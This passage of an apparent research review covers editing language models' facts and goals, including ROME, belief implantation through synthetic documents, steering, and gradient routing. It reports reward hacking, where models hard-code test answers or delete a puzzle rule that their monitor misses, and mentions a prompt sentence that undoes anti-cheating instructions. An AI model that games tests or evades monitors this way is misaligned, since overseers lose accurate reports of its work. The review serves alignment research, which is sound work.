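Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method for editing facts, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle, is located in, Seattle". To find where a model recalls the object, they use causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

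1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one of the recorded activation vectors.

The effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

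Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name.

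ROME treats one matrix of weights in such an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. A key k goes in and a value Wk comes out. The key represents the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. To get the key, the researchers average the MLP's activations for the subject's name over a set of random opening texts. They then search for a value v that makes the model give the new object, with a penalty for changing how it completes "[subject] is a". Finally, they update the matrix:

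W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk)/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the gap between the value the researchers want and the one the store currently returns for k. They estimate C, a summary of the keys already in use, from a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that make k return v, this update disturbs the existing key-value pairs least. It is called "rank one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this rank-one structure can reveal which layer somebody has edited.

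For example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W maps every key to itself, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and the new matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unrelated, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Related, (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeds without changing the unrelated key, but it unintentionally changes the related one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that such overlaps between a model's representations are the main source of unwanted side effects.

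C can reduce the damage to keys that come up often. Suppose the related key, u = (0.6, 0.8), is so common that C = I + 9uuᵀ. Its value then moves only to about (0.51, 0.89). But the value of the unrelated key (0, 1), which the edit did not change before, moves to about (0.64, 0.36). The method protects common keys by allowing larger changes to rare ones. That is sensible for facts but would be dangerous for goals, because the situations in which a bad goal does the most harm may be rare in any sample of ordinary text.

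ROME edits single facts well. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true statement with a false one. The new answer became more likely than the old one in almost every case and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the correct answer was more likely than the false one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact instead reduced that figure to 40.4%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before.

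The edits work in only one direction. If researchers edit a model to place the Space Needle in a different city, the model won't name the Space Needle when asked for that city's famous landmark unless they make a second edit.

### Knowing where to look doesn't show where to edit

ROME seemed to confirm that the way to change something in a network is to find it first. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already recall. They traced each fact and then used ROME to overwrite it at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, the edits to each fact should have worked best at the layers where its trace was strongest.

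The strength of a fact's trace at a layer did little to predict how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers trace strength and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

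The first of these percentages is a little misleading, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably came from the last layer's failure, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

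Many layers may be able to store a fact, and some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a piece of information, but not necessarily where a change would alter its answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the converse question, whether a successful edit at some location shows that the behaviour resides there. They studied truthfulness, which is closer to a goal than a fact like the location of the Space Needle. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers). An earlier method had used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, then steered the model at those heads. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than steering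 at 16 random heads.

The advantage disappeared when they improved the edits. They optimized the edit for a given set of heads using pairs of true and false answers, instead of computing each steering vector from average activations. At the 16 chosen heads, this made the model about as truthful and informative as training every layer's attention did. At 16 random heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient, none of which had scored well on the probes.

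These results are encouraging for anyone who only wants to change behaviour, because there may be many places to do it, but they make it harder to know what an edit has changed. Someone who overrides a goal at one layer may leave the old goal intact elsewhere, as with the facts in GPT-J. A leftover fact about the Space Needle does little harm, but a leftover goal could influence the model's behaviour again if an unusual prompt or later training weakened the override.

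### Consequences the edit doesn't reach

Someone who hears that Lionel Messi has joined a new club will also revise their beliefs about which league he plays in and probably about where he lives. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test whether models make them.

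One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. A model that had learned this would also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling and include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It would give the same answer whether the question referred to Prince as "Prince", "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". It would still list Tyka as his sister, and its answer about who his mother is would not change.

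Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of these further tests. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on questions that need two steps of reasoning, and performance falls as the number of steps grows. Larger models did better. Edits to famous subjects caused more logical errors, perhaps because a model stores more facts about them that would have to change. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's weights.

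ROME's design explains this failure. The method writes a value under the key for Prince's name, so a question about Carminowe uses a different key and retrieves whatever was there before. The update doesn't derive the new fact's consequences. By contrast, during pretraining a model trains on many documents that mention a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself.

### Implanting a belief with documents

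Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this feature of pretraining. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the false fact is true, and developers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this method with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME. The comparison used 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in the original ROME experiments.

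One of the implanted facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers asked for a program for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To see whether the belief held up, they told the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense. Separately, they had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. The researchers also trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted fact.

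| Method | Does the model use the fact in other tasks? | Does the belief survive challenge? | Do standard probes read it as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No | Much less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The system prompt results show why several tests are necessary. Beliefs set by the prompt passed the tests of use and the standard probes but often collapsed under pressure, so the model had probably been going along with the prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because it edits single facts. Slocum and colleagues had to break a detailed story into separate sentences for it, whereas the documents could contain the whole story.

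Even training on synthetic documents failed when the implanted facts contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated the true facts from the false ones. This search exposed most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that such a direction may pick up oddities of the synthetic text, so finding one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts.

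Training on documents has side effects too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training biases a model's representations towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the model accepted the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained this way became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, although their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

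To avoid a new round of training for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They hoped the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. When they put an unfamiliar fact in the tag and asked simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the tag 9% of the time. This rose to 65% for a model trained on 100 facts and 86% for one trained on 10,000. The models abandoned these beliefs under pressure more easily than beliefs produced by training on each fact separately.

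The tag works a little like the goal slot in Wentworth's proposal, except that the researchers created it by training instead of looking for an existing one. Developers might conceivably do the same for goals, but the experiment shows how hard it would be to tell whether a model had adopted a goal or was only acting as if it had. When Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag, they acknowledged that it might have learned to keep quiet about the tag without believing the fact any more firmly. A search for words such as "false" in the model's intermediate activations found no sign of disbelief. For facts about the model's own situation, they don't claim that the model believed them, because it might have been playing along.

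### What further training does to an edit

Companies usually change a model further after editing it, and they or their customers may fine-tune it for a new task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how fine-tuning affects edited facts in 254 combinations of model, editing method and training method. The table below shows what percentage of 1,000 edits to question-answering facts worked before and after training on unrelated multiple-choice questions. MEMIT is an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

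| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Most edits decayed, but no simple rule predicts how much. Full fine-tuning hardly affected MEMIT's edits to GPT-J but removed most of its edits to Llama 2. It even made a few failed edits to GPT-2 XL succeed. The success rate of AlphaEdit's edits to GPT-2 XL fell to about the 22% that Meng and colleagues had measured for the unedited model on the same kind of question.

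AlphaEdit's weakness may come from its main strength, which is that it limits side effects by confining each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite those directions because doing so doesn't hurt performance on the new task. If that is right, two of the requirements for setting a goal conflict. Isolating an edit from the rest of the model limits collateral damage, but it also means that nothing else depends on the edit, so nothing pushes later training to preserve it.

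Edited facts were also more fragile than facts learned in pretraining. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared the two by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on web text, factual statements, film reviews and instructions, with anything related to the edited facts removed. Editing reduced the model's recall of its original facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed during fine-tuning. Recall of the edited facts generally fell further, by an amount that depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning data. ROME's edits survived best when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edited statements.

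Freezing part of the network can help edits survive further training. When Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th, the model retained edited facts as well as it retained original ones. But Cheng and colleagues found that freezing just the edited layers and training the rest made edits decay more than training everything did. The two studies used different editing methods, and Wen and Zhang froze far more of the network, which may explain the disagreement. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit will survive just because training leaves the weights that hold it unchanged.

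All these models are old or small by current standards. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021, and Llama 3.1, the newest model in either study, from 2024. Neither study tested beliefs implanted with synthetic documents, which might last longer because they have more connections to the rest of what the model knows. Slocum and colleagues tested the robustness of such beliefs with arguments and instructions, not further training, so their results don't show whether the beliefs would survive it.

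### From a fact to a goal

A goal differs from a fact in ways that matter for each of these results. ROME needs a subject to supply the key, but a goal such as "be honest with the user" has no subject. It should affect what the model does in almost any context, and what it requires will vary with the context. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes closer to editing goals by applying ROME and other methods to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, using the phrase that describes an action to supply the key. But a judgement about one action is still a fairly self-contained statement, and a model could call lying wrong whenever asked and still lie when it was useful.

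An edited goal is also harder to test than an edited fact. An editor can check a fact with the original question, a few paraphrases and some questions about similar subjects. There is no such list for a goal, and the edit has to work much more reliably. Suppose an edited goal governed each of a model's decisions with a probability of 96.4%, the rate at which ROME's edits still held after rephrasing. If failures were independent, the chance of it governing a hundred decisions in a row would be less than 3%.

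Whether a small edit could change a goal everywhere depends on how the network represents it. The agent from the earlier variant of CoinRun gives a simple illustration. It follows

move = sign(1·a + 0·b)

where a is the direction of the wall and b is the direction of the coin. Treat the weights (1, 0) as the store, and apply ROME's formula to a single level in which the wall is to the right and the coin to the left. The key is (1, −1), the store now returns 1 (go right), and the editor wants −1 (go left). With C as the identity, Λ = −1, and the new weights are

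(1, 0) − 1·(1, −1) = (0, 1)

The agent now follows the coin in every level, although the editor corrected it in only one. The edit spread to the other levels because the agent already had a number for the coin's direction and used the same weights in all of them.

Now add a third number, c, which is +1 in levels with a red background and −1 in levels with a blue one. The agent ignores it, so its weights are (1, 0, 0). If the editor makes the same correction in a red level, the key is (1, −1, 1), and the new weights are (1/3, 2/3, −2/3). The edited agent still succeeds in every level where the wall and the coin are on the same side. Where they are on opposite sides, it follows the coin only half the time:

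| Wall | Coin | Background | Sum | Does the agent follow the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | Red | −1 | Yes |
| Right | Left | Blue | 1/3 | No |
| Left | Right | Red | −1/3 | No |
| Left | Right | Blue | 1 | Yes |

The edit has made the agent sensitive to something unrelated to either its old goal or its new one. Computing C from ordinary levels would prevent this if those levels had both colours, because the update would then avoid disturbing how the agent responds to colour. It would not help with a feature that is the same in every ordinary level. For a language model, such a feature might be whether it has a real opportunity to escape human control.

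On the pessimistic reading, facts are easier to edit than goals, and the results for facts are already poor. Edits computed from a model's internals don't carry over to simple logical consequences, and they often fail under challenge and decay during unrelated training. A goal has far more consequences than a fact. If Xu is right about heuristics, changing the goal would leave the old goal's heuristics in place, just as changing Prince's siblings leaves Carminowe's entry unchanged. A new goal might also conflict with most of what a model has learned to do, making it more like the inverse cube law than a plausible detail about Roman concrete. The model's own reasoning could then work against the new goal. Later training also might not be unrelated to the goal, since reinforcement learning might reward behaviour contrary to it.

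On the optimistic reading, an edit to a goal could spread further than an edit to a fact. A fact edit fails to spread because the model has stored the consequences elsewhere, but an agent that plans can work out the consequences of its goal each time it acts. If many decisions draw on one representation of the goal, changing that representation would change all of them. The Sokoban agent offers some support, because it built a complete and successful route around a change to its plan. Wang and Veitch also show that editing a single attention head can alter a very general behaviour. Training on documents can implant goal-like behaviours as well as isolated facts, and Sheshadri and colleagues used it to implant several of those in AuditBench.

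Much of this support is indirect. The Sokoban experiment didn't change the agent's goal, and the failure of single-layer patches to redirect GPT-OSS-20B is what one would expect if the model had no single central representation of its goal. Sutradhar and Roger also cite research showing that narrow training and targeted edits can change behaviour far beyond what anyone intended. Emergent misalignment, one example, suggests that a model's broad dispositions are fairly easy to change, which is encouraging, but much harder to change precisely.

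The pessimistic reading seems stronger for edits computed from a model's internals than for training. The method that implanted facts most deeply was training on a large number of documents, which didn't require knowing where the model stored the facts. Interpretability helped test whether the model really believed them. If goals turn out to be similar, developers will install them by some form of training and use the model's internals to check the result, and they will need to repeat the check after each later round of training. But Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only isolated factual beliefs, and that safety work may need to implant values or whole systems of connected beliefs.

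## Removing, amplifying, redirecting and installing goals compared

Changing a model's goals can mean making it flatter users less, removing its tendency to flatter altogether, directing the same planning ability toward a different goal, or giving it a goal it has never pursued. These changes probably get harder in that order, because each requires the developer to know more about the network than the one before.

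| Intervention | What the editor has to find or build | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress or amplify a tendency | One direction that changes the behaviour | The direction changes other behaviour too |
| Remove a tendency | Every part of the network that produces it | The tendency comes back |
| Redirect a goal | The place where the network specifies what it is after | The network takes its goal from somewhere else |
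| Install a new goal | A target, its links to planning and knowledge, and priority over other goals | The model knows about the goal but doesn't pursue it |

Suppose three parts of a network push a model towards cheating on its tasks, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and the model cheats whenever the total is above zero. An editor can stop the cheating by subtracting 7 from the total, without locating any of the parts. Removing the tendency requires finding all three, because deleting only the two strongest leaves a total of 1, which later training could build up again. Redirection can also fail if the editor misses some of the parts. If the three parts pull an agent towards one place and the editor turns only the strongest towards another, the agent is pulled equally towards both, with a strength of 3 each way. A newly installed goal would have to outweigh everything already there, and it would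 have no effect unless the model used it in planning.

### Turning a tendency down

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), extracting one requires only a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can subtract the vector while the finished model generates text. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops afterwards.

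Preventative steering seems backwards, because it pushes the model towards the bad trait as it learns. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains that the steering supplies the trait as a constant dose, so training is under less pressure to write it into the weights. If fitting the data takes a shift of 3 along the trait's direction and the steering supplies 2, training has to supply only 1, and that 1 is all that remains when the steering stops. (Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes the direction during training instead.)

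Chen and Andy Arditi recommended the preventative version because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it for other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, and repeated the training at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering reduced it only to 28–76% for sycophancy and 70–95% for hallucination.

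Subtracting the vector from the finished model brought both traits below 6%. The text was usually coherent, but coherence fell to 40% when Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the original models, which had never learned the traits from the fine-tuning data and had much less to suppress, so these figures don't show that steering after training works better.

The hallucination vector affected refusals of harmful requests more than it affected hallucination. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the share that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model, and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. This unintended improvement probably occurred because training on the hallucination data had itself weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, some of them bad. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose from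 8.2% to 11.9%, and on another test, XSTest, the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU accuracy never varied by more than 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so a developer who measured only general ability would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes are especially uncertain.

Steering after training has similar side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became consistently easier to jailbreak.

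### Steering against reward hacking

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried suppression on a more realistic task in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. Qwen3.5-27B used tools to solve programming problems in sessions of up to 120 turns. In half of the trials, the problem's test cases were corrupted so that the model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. The honest course was to submit a correct program even though it would fail.

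The researchers computed one steering vector from passages in which the model decided to cheat and passages in which it declined to. They found another by optimization, searching for a vector that made sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" more likely and the model's own cheating thoughts less likely. They applied the vectors either by adding a fixed amount to every activation or by capping:

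h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

Here v has length 1 and points towards cheating. With a cap of τ = −8, an activation whose projection on v is 5 moves back by 13 along v, while one whose projection is −10 does not change. The table gives results for 30 problems, each attempted twice.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the uncorrupted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
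| Written principles against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Average-difference vector, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Average-difference vector, −6 added | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimized vector, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimized vector, 16 added | 0% | 92% | 82% |

A single direction was enough to stop nearly all the cheating. The rise in the solve rate from 75% to 82% is not good evidence of improved ability, because with 60 attempts the 90% interval around the original 75% runs from 65% to 83%. In these results, capping preserved the model's ability no better than addition did, even though it leaves most activations unchanged, which is supposed to make it gentler.

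The prompt did about as well as the steering. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile. They found that adding one sentence, which told the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests, undid most of the prompt's benefit. That comparison didn't include a steered model given the same sentence, so it doesn't establish whether steering has the same weakness.

The vectors also worked outside programming, but less well. On 309 written tasks that invite a different kind of cheating, the average-difference vector reduced the rate from 42% to 28%. An optimized vector cut it to 6%, but the researchers had rebuilt that vector for the new tasks, and the share of broken answers rose from 4% to 11%. In another test, the model wrote short stories whose main character had to answer an awkward question. Steering towards cheating made the characters lie more, and steering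 away from it reduced their lying by a smaller amount. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than cheating at programming. It may also represent something narrower that helps it in the main test, since Meek and colleagues found that steering away from cheating pushes the model to finish its turn and submit what it has.

### Removing a tendency

The closest thing to a large body of evidence on removal comes from unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge or abilities from a trained model, and the results are discouraging. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) summarises earlier research as showing that fine-tuning on a few examples can usually restore the ability. Models relearn quickly even after researchers remove the neurons most associated with a concept. Two proposed explanations are that unlearning methods mostly bypass what a model knows without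 erasing it, and that researchers can't identify all the relevant parts after training. For example, if a tendency depends on eleven parts and an editor has a 90% chance of finding each, independently, the chance of finding them all is 0.9^11, or about 31%.

With gradient routing, the developer avoids the search by deciding in advance where the network will learn something. During training, the developer lets chosen examples update only a designated part of the network, and later deletes that part. Filtering the unwanted examples out of the training data works only if somebody has labelled them all. When Cloud and colleagues routed a few labelled examples, the network also learned related, unlabelled material in the same part, an effect they call absorption. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, with only some of the forest stories labelled, and routing was better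 than filtering at removing the model's ability to write about forests. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, an improved version of routing gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping the model's other knowledge.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking. They added two sets of new neurons to a model whose original weights they froze. One set, R, stays in the finished model, and the other, F, does not. A monitor flags answers it recognises as cheating, and the two sets learn from different updates:

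g_R = ∇(L_unflagged + L_anchor)

g_F = ∇(L_unflagged + 2·L_flagged)

Each gradient is taken with respect to its own set's weights. L_anchor comes from separate tasks that allow no cheating. F is switched off during these tasks so that R learns to work without it. The monitor determines only which neurons learn from an answer. It never changes the reward, so training doesn't favour answers that fool the monitor.

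To test this, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and a program to check it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that trick and learned to delete the rule instead. It did so in about 26% of its answers, but a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

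With routing, the full model used the first trick in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers deleted F, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted F without having routed anything to it, the cheating rate was roughly 22%. Preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the steered model solved fewer puzzles.

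This experiment removed a goal-like tendency more completely than the others, and it needed only a monitor that recognised some of the cases. But the model was acquiring that tendency during the same training, in neurons that the researchers had set aside for it. The procedure cannot remove a goal that is already spread through a finished model's original weights, which is what an audit might find.

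### Moving the cheese

The best-known attempt at redirection used a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese placed somewhere in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) could partly predict which it would do from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

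The researchers found 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. Eleven had high values where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the values in these eleven channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases. It also changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so the channels carried some other information too.

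They then set a single number in one channel to +5.5, at a position of their choosing, and the network often headed there. To measure this, they took the probability p of each correct move along the direct path and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which allows paths of different lengths to be compared. In small mazes with no cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all possible destinations. Editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. These figures sound higher than they are, because a network that scored 0.647 on a ten-step path would follow it without a single wrong move only 1.3% of the time (0.647^10), though it might still arrive after a detour. Destinations far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

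Putting real cheese at the destination worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The edit strengths are also consistent with several parts of the network acting at once. The researchers tuned the strength of each edit separately and settled on +5.5 when editing one channel alone, but only +1.0 per channel when editing all eleven together.

Wentworth's retargeting proposal would change what a system searches for. The channel edit instead changed where the network acted as if the cheese was, and the network kept seeking cheese, or the corner, as before. Editing the channels can send the network to a place but can't give it a goal that has no location, such as taking as few left turns as possible.

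In the same study, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. This complicates the easiest step in the ordering, because a direction that suppresses a tendency may not amplify it. An editor has to test each effect separately.

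### A correct belief that changes nothing

Redirection should be easy if a model's decision depends on a belief that the editor can find. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied a case where this looked likely. Agents received a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and a list of three items. The agent was supposed to act if only one draft matched and ask which one if several did. Many models asked even when the answer was obvious, and four of the five that the researchers studied did so at least 84% of the time.

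In four of the five models, a probe indicated that the activations marked the request as clear even when the model asked an unnecessary question. This counts against the natural explanation that the models mistook clear requests for ambiguous ones. The researchers then changed this representation in two of the models. Pushing it further towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 unnecessary questions in one model and none of 76 in the other, but this is a weak test because the activations already marked the requests as clear. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" is more informative. This should have made the models ask more, but it produced no questions in 13 attempts in one model and one in 12 in the other. With so few attempts, the true rates could still be as high as 23% and 35%, respectively.

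A different direction did control the decision. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question, then moved the activations along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt. This turned between 72% and 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model, but it required pushing the activations well past the values typical of cases where the model acted. When the researchers moved the activations only to those typical values, between 12% and 20% of decisions changed in four models and 75% in the fifth. Random directions changed almost no decisions, but they were tested only with this smaller push.

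The belief signal was useless for editing, but using it to decide when to intervene made the edit more precise. One of the Qwen models received the push only when one probe classified the request as clear and the other predicted a question. Over three runs of 200 requests, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model still asked nearly all its legitimate questions. Prompting it not to ask unnecessary questions made matters slightly worse.

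### Learning when not to apply the edit

Steering needs probes and extra code whenever the model runs, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to write the correction into the weights. They used LoRA to train each model on corrected examples, once changing only the layers around where steering had worked and once allowing changes in every layer. A model passed only if it needed at most half as many corrections from a simulated supervisor, halved the supervisor's overall workload, lost at most 10 in 100 legitimate questions, and dropped at most five points on a test of general ability.

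| Model | Changes near the causal layer | Changes in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localizing training to where the decision happened helped with Qwen and hurt with the other models. On those models, ordinary training on all layers passed in nine of ten runs, and localized training passed in one of ten. The researchers twice wrote down a rule to predict which method would suit a new model, and both rules failed. These results extend what Hase and colleagues found for facts to an agent's decision. Here the researchers had located the decision with a causal test, which is stronger evidence than a trace.

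Gemma's failure is the most relevant to goals. The localized edit taught it never to ask questions, so it acted on all 100 clear requests and all 100 ambiguous ones. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only clear requests. The researchers then varied how many of Gemma's 26 layers they trained. With 3 layers, the model couldn't learn the correction. With 8 to 12, it learned to stop asking. It learned to act on clear requests and ask about ambiguous ones only with 18. A goal such as honesty involves far more conditions than this, so an edit large enough to change behaviour in the tested cases may be too small to install the goal.

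Another failure in the same project needed no edit. In 45–67% of episodes, three of the models repeated a question after it had been answered. The researchers rechecked two of these models and found that they did this because the surrounding software hadn't shown them their own earlier question. Once it did, the problem disappeared.

### Building a place for a goal

Someone who can't find a place in a trained model to write a goal might create that place during training. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to do this on a small scale. They trained a language model so that everything it learned from predicting the word "California" went through one number in its activations. Raising that number afterwards made the model write about California. They also trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a grid, called Diamond and Ghost, and routed the two behaviours to different modules.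 When they deleted the Ghost module, the agent favoured Diamond, even when they had labelled only 1% of the training data. This comes closer than the other experiments to switching between goals, but training had already taught the agent both goals, and deleting the module only removed one of them.

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, built switches into an existing model, Phi-3-Mini. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each activation vector as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. At first they filled in the correct flags themselves, so that the model could learn to use them. They then stopped and trained the model to fill them in, with a loss of

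L = L_text + λ·L_flags

where L_flags measures how far the flags are from their correct values and λ grows during training. Nothing in this loss requires the model to use the flags when it writes, but it did. Asked for a funny story with the flags for programming, animals and dogs forced on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel.

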